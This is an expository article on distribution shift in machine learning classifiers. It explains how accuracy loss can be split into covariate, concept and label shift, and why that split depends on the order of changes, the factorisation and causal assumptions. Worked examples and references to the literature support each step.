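# Decomposing out-of-distribution accuracy loss into covariate, concept and label shift, and why the parts cannot be measured directly

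## The three kinds of shift and what each does to accuracy

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Engineers fit it to labelled examples and judge it by its accuracy, the share of new examples it classifies correctly. The examples it receives in use often come from a different probability distribution than the ones used to fit it, although both steps usually rely on the two distributions being the same. This can happen when a hospital installs a scanner whose images differ from the old one's, or when spammers change their wording. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, or dataset shift, and it can make the accuracy measured before release a poor guide to accuracy in use.

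The training examples come from the source distribution, $P$, and the examples the classifier is used on come from the target distribution, $Q$. Accuracy loss is source accuracy minus target accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive loss means that the classifier does worse in use. Source accuracy is accuracy on fresh examples from $P$, so the loss excludes overfitting, which is the gap between accuracy on the training examples and accuracy on fresh ones from $P$.

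Accuracy can fall by ten points because the inputs have become harder, because the mix of classes has changed, or because the correct labels for the same inputs have changed. These causes need different remedies. Decomposing the loss means saying how many of the ten points each change accounts for, which requires exact definitions.

### One distribution, written two ways

Let $x$ stand for an input and $y$ for its true class, or label. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination, and it factors in two ways:

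$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) illustrates the two factorisations, which describe the same population, with cholesterol levels and heart disease. The first combines how common each cholesterol level is, $p(x)$, with the probability that a person with that level is ill, $p(y\mid x)$. The second combines how common it is to be ill or healthy, $p(y)$, with the distribution of cholesterol levels in each group, $p(x\mid y)$.

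Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs. In the pure case, $p(y\mid x)$ stays fixed. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then leaves fewer heavy smokers among the inputs, but the risk attached to any given habit stays the same.

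Label shift is a change in the class frequencies, $p(y)$. In the pure case, $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. For example, during an epidemic more of the patients in a waiting room have the disease, but the disease still causes the same symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, the distribution of labels given an input. In the pure case, $p(x)$ stays fixed. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so the correct label for the same drink depends on the region.

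These are not three independent dials. If $p(y)$ changes while $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed, then $p(x)$ generally moves too, and so does $p(y\mid x)$. Bayes' theorem gives the new value:

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,q(y)/p(y)}{\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,q(k)/p(k)}.$$

So a pure label shift, seen through the first factorisation, is usually both covariate shift and concept shift. The exception is when the input fully determines the class, because every $p(y\mid x)$ is then 0 or 1 and the formula leaves it unchanged. The same event is then both a pure label shift and a pure covariate shift, and no data could show that one name is more correct. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this ambiguity by also requiring that a change count as covariate shift only if $p(x\mid y)$ changes.

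### Where the names come from, and how they conflict

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. A 2009 chapter by Storkey listed six forms of dataset shift: simple covariate shift, prior probability shift (another name for label shift), sample selection bias, imbalanced data, domain shift (a change in how the inputs are measured) and source component shift (a change in the strength of the components that make up the data). The list did not include concept shift, which Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues added in 2012 in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They also shortened the list to three main kinds by treating sample selection bias as a cause of shift.

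They also tied the kinds of shift to causal direction. They defined covariate shift as arising only where the inputs determine the class, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift as arising only where the class produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Calculating accuracy does not require this restriction, but it is useful because a causal explanation is often the best available reason to believe that one of the conditional distributions did not change.

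Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside simultaneous changes in both factors because they considered them rarer and impossible to solve. Their rarity now looks doubtful. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) describes simultaneous changes in $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ as common in applications. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) monitored the two factors separately on INSECTS, a benchmark data stream with five documented change points, and found changes in both at all five.

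Researchers have never agreed on what to call these shifts. Among the definitions of covariate shift that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected, one required $p(y\mid x)$ to change, the reverse of the usual meaning. Researchers who work on data streams use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way and distinguishes "virtual drift", a change in $p(x)$, from "real drift", a change in $p(y\mid x)$. By that definition most label shifts are real drift, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists a change in class frequencies as one cause of real drift.

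"Label shift" is also used inconsistently. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in $p(y)$ with $p(y\mid x)$ fixed, which is covariate shift described by its effect on the labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the standard formula but illustrates it with a class that did not exist in the source, and groups it with concept shift under "semantic shift". Readers of a claim such as "most of the loss was concept shift" therefore have to check which conditional distribution the writer held fixed.

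### Accuracy as an average

Write $a(x)$ for the conditional accuracy, the probability that the classifier is right on input $x$. If 70% of patients with certain blood values are sick and the classifier calls all such patients sick, $a(x)$ is 0.7 there. Write $r(y)$ for the class recall, the share of class $y$'s members that the classifier labels correctly. Source accuracy is then an average in either of two ways:

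$$A_P = \int a_P(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \sum_y r_P(y)\,p(y).$$

Target accuracy has the same form with $Q$ and $q$ throughout. The classifier is the same function in both expressions, and only the data distribution changes.

**Covariate shift.** With $p(y\mid x)$ fixed and the classifier fixed, $a(x)$ cannot change. Only the weights in the average do, and the loss is

$$L = \int a(x)\,[\,p(x)-q(x)\,]\,dx.$$

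Suppose inputs fall into two groups, easy and hard. In both the source and the target, the classifier is right on 95% of easy inputs and 70% of hard ones. Easy inputs make up 90% of the source, so source accuracy is $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 70 = 92.5\%$. They make up only half of the target, so accuracy there is ten points lower, at $0.5 \times 95 + 0.5 \times 70 = 82.5\%$.

If the mix instead shifts from even to 90% easy, accuracy rises by ten points. Accuracy falls when the inputs that became more common are harder than those that became rarer, and rises when they are easier. A large change in $p(x)$ can also leave accuracy unchanged, as when a camera system meets entirely different streets but is right just as often on them. The loss is at most the share of probability that moved multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest conditional accuracy. In the two-group case,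 40% of the probability moved and the difference is 25 points, which gives exactly the ten points lost. With more than two groups, the loss is often well below this bound, so a measured distance between source and target inputs can bound the loss but not predict it.

**Label shift.** With $p(x\mid y)$ fixed, each class looks the way it did before, so the classifier catches the same share of it. Recall stays constant and the class frequencies move:

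$$L = \sum_y r(y)\,[\,p(y)-q(y)\,].$$

A screening test that finds 80% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy has an accuracy of $0.1 \times 80 + 0.9 \times 90 = 89\%$ when prevalence is 10%. If prevalence rises to 50%, accuracy falls to $0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 90 = 85\%$. With two classes, the loss is the rise in prevalence times the difference between the recalls, here $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ points. If prevalence instead fell to 1%, accuracy would rise to 89.9%. A test with equal recall in both classes has the same accuracy at every prevalence.

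The probability that someone who tests positive is sick changes much more than accuracy does, rising from 47% at 10% prevalence to 89% at 50% prevalence. This means $p(y\mid x)$ nearly doubles for a positive result, even though the test's two error rates stay the same.

**Concept shift.** Now $p(x)$ stays fixed and the conditional accuracy changes underneath it:

$$L = \int p(x)\,[\,a_P(x)-a_Q(x)\,]\,dx.$$

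In the two-group example, suppose accuracy drops from 95% to 90% on easy inputs and from 70% to 50% on hard ones, while the mix stays at 90 to 10. Overall accuracy becomes $0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 50 = 86\%$, a loss of 6.5 points. The small drop on easy inputs contributes 4.5 of these points and the large drop on hard inputs contributes only 2, because hard inputs are rare. If the mix and the labels both change, accuracy falls to 70%, and there is no unique way to divide the 22.5-point loss between the two causes.

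Concept shift has the widest possible range of effects on accuracy. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats, which would turn a two-class accuracy of 92.5% into 7.5%. With three or more classes, concept shift can also leave $a(x)$ unchanged, if probability moves only between classes that the classifier does not choose at $x$. It can even raise accuracy, if the labels that the classifier already gives become more likely to be correct.

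### What happens to the best possible classifier

A loss of accuracy does not always mean that a new classifier is needed. The most accurate classifier possible picks the class with the highest $p(y\mid x)$ at each $x$. Each kind of shift affects that rule differently.

Pure covariate shift doesn't change the best possible classifier. If $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same at every input, so does the best prediction, however often each input occurs. In Storkey's example, the risk that goes with a person's own smoking habits doesn't depend on other people's habits. If the classifier was already the best possible, retraining therefore can't recover the ten points of accuracy lost to the harder mix of inputs.

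Covariate shift leaves $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged, so it cannot move the optimal boundary between two classes, yet it is often illustrated with pictures in which the boundary moves. Moreno-Torres and colleagues draw one in which each class has its own bell curve and the curve of one class slides towards the other. That changes $p(y\mid x)$ in the region between the curves, so the example does not meet the definition of covariate shift.

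When a model family cannot express the true relationship, however, the best model in that family can depend on $p(x)$. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data will fit best where the data are dense. Shimodaira showed that in this setting, the best weight for each training example in large samples is the density of its input in the target population divided by its density in the observed data. Storkey regards the benefit of this weighting as computational, a way to make do with a simpler model in the region that matters. Either way, a classifier that learned little about a sparsely sampled region can still gain from new data there.

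Label shift changes how much evidence the most accurate rule needs before it predicts a class. In the screening example, that rule calls a person sick when the evidence outweighs the prior odds of being healthy, which are 9 to 1 at 10% prevalence and 1 to 1 at 50%. A positive result is eight times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one (80% against 10%), which is enough to outweigh odds of 1 to 1 but not 9 to 1. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow the test at 50% prevalence, but to call everyone healthy at 10%, which scores 90% against the test's 89%. No clinic would call everyone healthy, since plain accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, but the example shows how far a change in class frequencies can move the optimum. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* makes the same point with a pandemic, which raises the probability of disease given the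 same symptoms. If the new frequencies are known, no retraining is necessary. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the standard adjustment, which multiplies each predicted probability by the ratio of new to old class frequency and rescales, as in Bayes' theorem above.

A change in the best decision boundary does not imply a loss of accuracy, either. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example of label shift with one measured input and two classes, centred at 1.5 and −1.5, each with variance 0.5. When the class at 1.5 grows from 50% of cases to 80%, they observe that the old boundary at 0 becomes suboptimal. The best boundary is now at about −0.23. But by symmetry the old boundary has the same recall in both classes, 98.3%, so its accuracy stays at 98.3%. The new optimum is about 0.4 points more accurate than the old classifier, and comparing source accuracy with target accuracy cannot reveal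 this gap.

Under concept shift, the best rule changes wherever a different class becomes the most probable. Oda measured how much retraining helps on simulated streams, with ten runs of each. On two streams whose labelling rule changed, retraining raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7% and from 60.4% to 86.2%. On a stream where only $p(x)$ changed, retraining with 2,000 new labels raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Oda therefore recommends retraining after real drift (a change in the labelling rule) and keeping the deployed model after virtual drift (a change in $p(x)$ alone).

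That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but in these streams the labeling rule itself changed, and concept shift can be milder. In the two-group example, suppose there are two classes and every input in a group shares that group's conditional accuracy. After the shift, the classifier is right 90% of the time on easy inputs and 50% on hard ones, so the other class is not more probable at any input, and the classifier is still the best possible. The labels have become noisier, and retraining on any amount of data will not recover the 6.5 points.

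### Density ratios, reweighting and overlap

Under pure covariate shift, labelled source data can stand in for labelled target data. The device is the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, which is how much more likely an input is in the target than in the source. Weight each source example by it, and the weighted share of correct answers estimates target accuracy:

$$A_Q = \int a(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx.$$

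In the two-group example, an easy input has ratio $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and a hard one has ratio $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Among 1,000 labelled source examples, the classifier is right on 855 of the 900 easy ones and 70 of the 100 hard ones. Multiplying these counts by their ratios gives 475 and 350, which sum to 825. The estimated target accuracy is therefore 825 out of 1,000, or 82.5%, and calculating it requires no labelled target examples.

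Because the density ratio $w(x)$ averages 1 over the source, the pure covariate loss equals minus the covariance, over source inputs, between $w(x)$ and the conditional accuracy. The shift lowers accuracy to the extent that it puts more weight on inputs where the classifier is less accurate. If the density ratio and the conditional accuracy are uncorrelated, accuracy does not change.

For label shift, the weight is the ratio $q(y)/p(y)$, which has one value per class. In the screening example it is 5 for the sick and about 0.56 for the healthy. Of 1,000 source patients, the test correctly labels 80 sick and 810 healthy people. Weighting these counts gives 400 plus 450, or 850 out of 1,000, an accuracy of 85%. Reweighting source examples cannot account for concept shift, because it changes how much each example counts but the labels still follow the source's $p(y\mid x)$.

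Dividing by $p(x)$ requires the source to contain every input that the target contains. The region of inputs that occur in both is called the overlap. Where only the target has inputs, the ratio would be infinite and there is no source example to apply it to. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, states the requirement formally for inputs and labels together: any event with zero probability under the source must also have zero probability under the target. He calls this a rather strong assumption.

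Reweighting can correct for covariate shift only if the source data includes the kinds of inputs found in the target, and this condition is easy to violate. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease that affects older men. The company could easily get blood from sick patients but not from healthy older men, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly using differences unrelated to the disease, such as age, hormones and diet. In real use, the test would have had to classify healthy older men, but the source data contained none to reweight. The same chapter's standard example of covariate shift, training on photographs of cats and dogs and then classifying cartoons, has the same problem because the training data contains no cartoons.

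*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) names two kinds of drift in the inputs. A "zoom-in" drift moves them towards a region that the source data covered thinly, and an "expansionary" drift moves them into a region that it did not cover. Reweighting the source examples can in principle correct for zoom-in drift, though a few examples then carry most of the weight. It cannot correct for expansionary drift because there are no source examples in the new region to reweight.

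Without overlap between source and target inputs, concept shift is not even well defined. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the source distribution does not determine $p(y\mid x)$ at inputs that the source never produces. One can assign it any value there without changing the source, so the average change in $p(y\mid x)$ over target inputs has no definite value. They instead pair source inputs with target inputs, mostly close neighbours, and compare the labels within each pair. This quantity is well defined, but it depends on what one counts as close, which the original definition did not. Oda's monitor is more cautious and returns a third verdict, "incomparable", when the two sets of inputs are almost disjoint.

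### What an analyst may hold

How much of this anyone can compute depends on the data to hand. Three or four kinds are typical:

- Labelled source data. These give source accuracy, the recall of each class and the source class frequencies.
- Unlabelled target inputs. These are cheap, since the classifier receives them anyway. They give $q(x)$, and with it the density ratio inside the overlap, which is enough to find target accuracy if the shift is purely covariate.
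- Target class frequencies without matching inputs, for instance from public health statistics. As Kouw and Loog note, these suffice for reweighting if the shift is purely a label shift.
- Target inputs with their labels, usually few. These give target accuracy directly, and concept shift cannot be estimated without them, because $q(y\mid x)$ is a fact about inputs and labels observed together.

Unlabelled inputs from the target can sometimes be used to estimate class frequencies that aren't known. If the screening test comes back positive for 45% of people in the target, and only prevalence has changed, then prevalence $q$ must satisfy $0.8q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.45$, which gives 50%. This estimate depends on the assumption that only prevalence has changed. Tasche argues that without target labels or any assumption about the type of shift, target inputs aren't enough to meaningfully predict the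 labels, or even their frequencies. In the example of the swapped cats and dogs, the unlabelled pictures would look exactly as they did before, so they would not reveal the swap.

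## Why the same loss can be divided in several ways

An analyst with unlimited labelled data from both source and target would know $P$ and $Q$ exactly, and could find the total loss by subtracting one accuracy from the other. Dividing that loss among causes would still require choices that the data don't determine, and a different choice can turn the same part from a loss into a gain.

### Two orders, two answers

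The usual tool is a mixed distribution, a hypothetical distribution that takes some factors from the source and the rest from the target. Let $M$ combine the target's inputs with the source's labelling, so that its density is $q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Nobody draws data from $M$, but the classifier has a definite accuracy on it, $A_M$. Subtracting and adding $A_M$ gives

$$A_P - A_Q = (A_P - A_M) + (A_M - A_Q).$$

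Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because the middle terms cancel. Only $p(x)$ differs between $P$ and $M$, so the first bracket is a covariate part. Only $p(y\mid x)$ differs between $M$ and $Q$, so the second is a concept part. Written as averages,

$$L = \int a_P(x)\,[\,p(x)-q(x)\,]\,dx + \int q(x)\,[\,a_P(x)-a_Q(x)\,]\,dx.$$

In the two-group example with both changes at once, the share of easy inputs falls from 90% to 50%, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% on easy inputs and from 70% to 50% on hard ones. Overall accuracy drops from 92.5% to 70%, a loss of 22.5 points. $M$ has the new mix but the old conditional accuracies of 95% and 70%, so $A_M$ is 82.5%. The covariate part is therefore 10 points and the concept part is 12.5.

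The labelling can also change before $p(x)$ does. This gives a different mixed distribution, $p(x)\,q(y\mid x)$, which keeps the source's inputs and takes the target's labelling. Accuracy on it is $0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 50 = 86\%$, so the concept part is now 6.5 points and the covariate part is 16. Concept shift accounts for less than a third of the loss in this order, compared with more than half when $p(x)$ changes first.

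The two orders differ because accuracy multiplies how common an input is by how often the classifier gets it right. When both numbers change, part of the effect belongs to neither change alone. That part is the interaction:

$$\int [\,q(x)-p(x)\,]\,[\,a_P(x)-a_Q(x)\,]\,dx.$$

The share of easy inputs fell by 40 percentage points and accuracy on them fell by 5 points, which contributes $-0.4 \times 5 = -2$ points. The share of hard inputs rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy on them fell by 20 points, which contributes $0.4 \times 20 = 8$ points. The interaction is therefore 6 points, all of which is attributed to whichever factor changes second. The interaction is zero if accuracy falls by the same amount on every input.

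The order of the changes can even determine whether a part is a loss or a gain. Suppose that accuracy in the target is instead 60% on easy inputs and 80% on hard ones. Target accuracy is again 70%, and changing $p(x)$ first again gives a covariate loss of 10 points. If $p(y\mid x)$ changes first, accuracy falls to 62%, then rises to 70% as hard inputs become more common. The change in $p(x)$ now gives a gain of 8 points, because accuracy is now higher on the hard inputs than on the easy ones.

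Both orders are reasonable. Changing $p(x)$ first measures the concept part on the new inputs, as the accuracy the classifier would gain if the old labelling still held. Changing $p(y\mid x)$ first measures it on the old inputs, as the accuracy the classifier would lose under the new labelling.

Machine learning researchers usually change $p(x)$ first. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which presents a method for finding the subgroups that a shift hurts most, starts from this order. One practical advantage of this order is that reweighted source data can stand in for $M$, while the other mixed distribution requires reweighting labelled target data, which are usually scarcer. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) follows Cai and colleagues in taking a third route, through a distribution of inputs that source and target share.

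### Sharing out the interaction

An analyst who does not want to favour one order can report the interaction separately or average over the orders. The average is a Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. With two factors, each gets its own effect plus half the interaction.

| Division of the 22.5-point loss | Covariate part | Concept part | Interaction |
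|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $p(x)$ changes first | 10 | 12.5 | – |
| $p(y\mid x)$ changes first | 16 | 6.5 | – |
| Each change on its own | 10 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Average of the two orders | 13 | 9.5 | – |

An advantage of averaging is that if source and target swap places, the averaged parts only change sign, to −13 and −9.5. Always changing $p(x)$ first lacks this symmetry, since it gives a covariate part of 10 points in one direction and −16 in the other. But the average does not correspond to any single change that an engineer could make or undo. Its covariate part also depends on how $p(y\mid x)$ changed. If $p(y\mid x)$ had stayed fixed, the same change in inputs would account for 10 points rather than 13.

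This arithmetic is much older than its use on classifiers. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published it in 1955 to compare rates such as deaths in two populations. A population can have a higher death rate because its members are older, or because people of a given age die more often. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula. In the notation used here, with $k$ running over groups of inputs and $p_k$ and $q_k$ for their shares, it reads

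$$L = \sum_k \frac{a_{P,k}+a_{Q,k}}{2}\,(p_k-q_k) + \sum_k \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}\,(a_{P,k}-a_{Q,k}).$$

For the two groups, the first sum is $92.5 \times 0.4 - 60 \times 0.4 = 13$ and the second is $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 20 = 9.5$, so Kitagawa's averaged weights give exactly the two-factor Shapley split. She also described a three-component version that keeps the interaction as a separate term.

Two economists arrived at a regression version without knowing her work. Blinder (1973), in *Wage Discrimination*, and Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, studied differences in average pay between groups. Let $\bar X_m$ and $\bar X_f$ be the average characteristics of men and women, such as years of experience, and let $\beta_m$ and $\beta_f$ be the wage returns to those characteristics, which a separate regression estimates for each sex. Then

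$$\bar Y_m - \bar Y_f = (\bar X_m-\bar X_f)'\beta_m + \bar X_f'(\beta_m-\beta_f),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average wage, usually in logarithms. Economists call the first term explained and the second unexplained, and some interpret the second as discrimination. The first corresponds to covariate shift and the second to concept shift.

The formula values the difference in characteristics at men's returns. Valuing it at women's returns is equally legitimate and generally gives different parts with the same sum. Oaxaca (2009), in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, calls this the index number problem. He notes that one can also use any of infinitely many blends of the two sets of returns. Of those he lists, Reimers's gives each group half the weight, while Cotton's weights men's returns by the male share of the labour force. A classifier analyst who copied Cotton's rule, with nine source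 examples for every target example, would get a covariate part of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 16 = 10.6$ points and a concept part of 11.9. Collecting more target data would then change the split even if both distributions stayed the same.

The result is also ambiguous when an analyst divides the unexplained part among individual variables. In Oaxaca's example, the salary gap between male and female professors is 26.6 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm), and differences in average characteristics explain 17.6 of them. Degree type contributes −19.3 log points to the remaining 9 if the reference category is professors without an advanced degree, but −1.1 if it is professors with a doctorate. The choice of category is arbitrary, and the total stays at 9 because the regression's constant term offsets the change in degree type's contribution. The same problem arises when an analyst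 uses this regression method to divide a concept part among categorical inputs.

Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression method. The two methods give the same result when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are mutually exclusive categories, and the regression is a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares. The two-group example meets these conditions, since each answer is either right or wrong and each input is either easy or hard. The fitted coefficients are then the conditional accuracies. With more complicated inputs, the regression method assumes that expected loss is linear in the input variables. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, call this a strong assumption and warn that the terms are hard to interpret when it fails.

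A decomposition also differs from a regression that predicts errors, because it explains a change in the error rate between two datasets. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a 1993 manual that extends the arithmetic to any number of factors, gives a similar example about poverty. Race may help to predict who is poor in a given year, yet a change in racial composition may explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, blurred photographs may cause most of a classifier's mistakes but none of its loss of accuracy, if they are equally common and equally hard to classify in the source and the target.

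### Why label shift is not a third part

It is tempting to add a label part, so that a report on a failing model would list so many points each for covariate, concept and label shift. The factors $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ leave no room for one, because together they already fix the class frequencies:

$$p(y) = \int p(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

Once $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ have both changed to their target values, $p(y)$ has too, so no loss is left to attribute to label shift. Label shift is a change in the first factor of the alternative factorisation, $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the second factor captures how inputs are distributed within each class, which can also change.

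A pure label shift usually also changes $p(x)$. Luo and Ren (2024) prove in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that $p(x)$ must change if no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. With two classes, this condition requires only that their distributions differ.

The screening test shows how the two factorisations conflict. It detects 80% of sick people and clears 90% of healthy people, and its accuracy falls from 89% to 85% as prevalence rises from 10% to 50%. In the factorisation $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, only $p(y)$ has changed, so all 4 percentage points are label shift, regardless of the order in which the factors are changed.

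Now take the test result as the input $x$ and use $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ instead:

- Positive results make up $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 17\%$ of the source and $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 45\%$ of the target.
- In the source, the test is right for 8 of every 17 people who test positive (47.1%) and for 81 of every 83 who test negative (97.6%).
- In the target, it is right for 40 of every 45 positives (88.9%) and 45 of every 55 negatives (81.8%).
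- With the target's results and the source's conditional accuracies, overall accuracy is $0.45 \times 47.1 + 0.55 \times 97.6 \approx 74.9\%$.

The covariate part is therefore a loss of about 14.1 points, from 89% to 74.9%, and the concept part is a gain of about 10.1, from 74.9% to 85%. If $p(y\mid x)$ changes first, accuracy goes from 89% to 83.0% and then to 85%, so the concept part is a loss of 6 points and the covariate part is a gain of 2. Averaging the two orders gives a covariate loss of 6.1 points and a concept gain of 2.1. All of these figures are arithmetically correct, but someone who read only that covariate shift had lowered accuracy by 14 points might look for an unfamiliar kind of patient, when the only change was that the disease had spread.

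Some shifts do combine a label shift with a covariate shift. Tasche studies factorizable joint shift, in which the ratio $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$ is a function of the input times a function of the label. Building on an observation by Dong and colleagues, he shows that one can always interpret such a shift as a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or as the reverse. The loss can then be divided into a label part and a covariate part, but the division again depends on which shift comes first.

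For example, suppose that prevalence rises to 50% and that people who test positive are twice as likely as others to come to the clinic. Accuracy among the clinic's patients is 86.2%, a loss of 2.8 points. Taking the label shift first gives a label loss of 4 points and a covariate gain of 1.2. Taking the covariate shift first gives a covariate loss of 6.1 points and a label gain of 3.3. Selecting people by their test result also raises the share who are sick, so prevalence among the clinic's patients is 62%, and the label step is not the same as the change from $p(y)$ to $q(y)$.

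Measures of the size of a shift avoid the problem of order, though not the choice of factorisation. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, let $t$ record whether an example comes from the source or the target, and measure how much information the example carries about $t$. The chain rule of information theory splits this exactly:

$$I(x,y;t) = I(x;t) + I(y;t\mid x).$$

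The first term measures covariate shift and the second measures concept shift. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) uses the same identity with equal numbers of examples from each side. Equal numbers in the screening test give a total of 0.147 bits, of which 0.068 is covariate shift and 0.079 is concept shift. The other factorisation assigns all 0.147 bits to label shift. These quantities are never negative and do not depend on the classifier, so they cannot show whether a change raised or lowered its accuracy.

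### Letting the causes decide

Most people would describe the screening example as label shift, because disease produces test results and not the other way round. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) turn this intuition into a method in *Why did the Model Fail?*. They argue that attributing a loss is ill-specified until one says which mechanisms generated the data and could have changed.

Their example is a model that predicts a number $y$ as $\phi x$, where $\phi$ is a constant, and whose performance measure is the mean squared error. In one scenario the label produces the input: $y$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_1$ and variance 1, and $x$ is $y$ plus noise of variance 1. The mean of $y$ then moves to $\mu_2$. In the other scenario the input produces the label, so $x$ and $y$ exchange roles and the mean of $x$ moves. The error rises by the same amount in both:

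$$(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2).$$

When $\phi = 0.5$ and the mean moves from 0 to 2, the rise is 1. Zhang and colleagues want a method to assign all of it to $p(y)$ in the first scenario and all of it to $p(x)$ in the second. This requires knowing the causal direction.

The example proves that the change in error is not enough to identify the cause. An analyst who knew both distributions, and assumed that only one mechanism had changed, could still tell the scenarios apart, because $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed while $p(y\mid x)$ changes in the first, and the reverse happens in the second. This comparison no longer works when both factors change in both factorisations. Zhang and colleagues point out that observational data do not in general reveal causal structure, so the causal direction has to come from knowledge of the subject.

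Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, the distribution of that variable given its direct causes. They treat the $n$ factors as players in a cooperative game. For any set $S$ of factors, they form the mixed distribution in which the factors in $S$ take their target versions and the others keep their source versions. In terms of accuracy, the value $v(S)$ is source accuracy minus accuracy on that mixed distribution. If $C$ is the set of all factors, the part of factor $d$ is its Shapley value:

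$$s_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{d\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[\,v(S\cup\{d\})-v(S)\,\big].$$

This is the loss added when $d$ changes, averaged over all orders in which the factors could change. With two factors, it is the average of the 10 and 16 points from before. Three factors give six orders and eight sets to evaluate, and ten give 1,024 sets, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations when the graph is large.

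The parts always sum to the total loss. A factor gets zero if it did not change or if its change never affects performance. The method's predecessor, *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), lacks the last property. It uses Shapley values to attribute the change in the distribution itself, so a large change in a variable counts even if it has no effect on the model's errors.

In the screening example, if the causal graph has an arrow from disease to test result, the method divides the loss between $p(y)$ and $p(x\mid y)$ and assigns all 4 points to $p(y)$. If the arrow is reversed, the method gives the covariate loss of 6.1 points and the concept gain of 2.1. Zhang and colleagues tried a reversed graph on simulated data and also found that both factors received a share. They think such an attribution may still be meaningful, though less succinct.

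A graph with more variables gives a finer division. Zhang and colleagues took a model of deaths in intensive care, fitted to hospitals in the American Midwest, and applied it to hospitals in the South. Its Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this to the age distribution. They knew the age distribution had changed because they had removed some older patients from the source data, but they did not know its correct share of the increase.

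All this assumes that the analyst knows the graph, that the data include every variable in it, and that the factors can change independently. Singh and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to know the full graph when there are many variables. They instead divide the inputs into baseline variables $W$, such as age, and other variables $Z$, such as treatments. They then change $p(W)$, $p(Z\mid W)$ and $p(Y\mid W,Z)$ in that order. This doesn't require knowing the causal links between individual variables, but it uses a single order, whereas the Shapley value averages over the possible orders. They say the result is easier to interpret when $W$ is causally upstream of the other variables, so some causal knowledge still helps in choosing the groups.

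Even a graph with two variables can be disputed. For pathology slides, Zhang and colleagues draw the arrow from image to label, because pathologists assign the labels by looking at the images. One could also draw it from disease to image, since a tumour makes the tissue look abnormal. The choice depends on whether "label" means the pathologist's verdict or the patient's condition, and the two can change for different reasons.

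### Which variables the data contain

Every split so far also depends on what $x$ includes. Suppose the easy group is patients under 60, the hard group is patients over 60, and the classifier does not receive their age. Age is unrelated to the inputs the classifier receives, and accuracy within each age group is the same at every input. As in the pure covariate case, the share of younger patients falls from 90% to 50% and nothing else changes.

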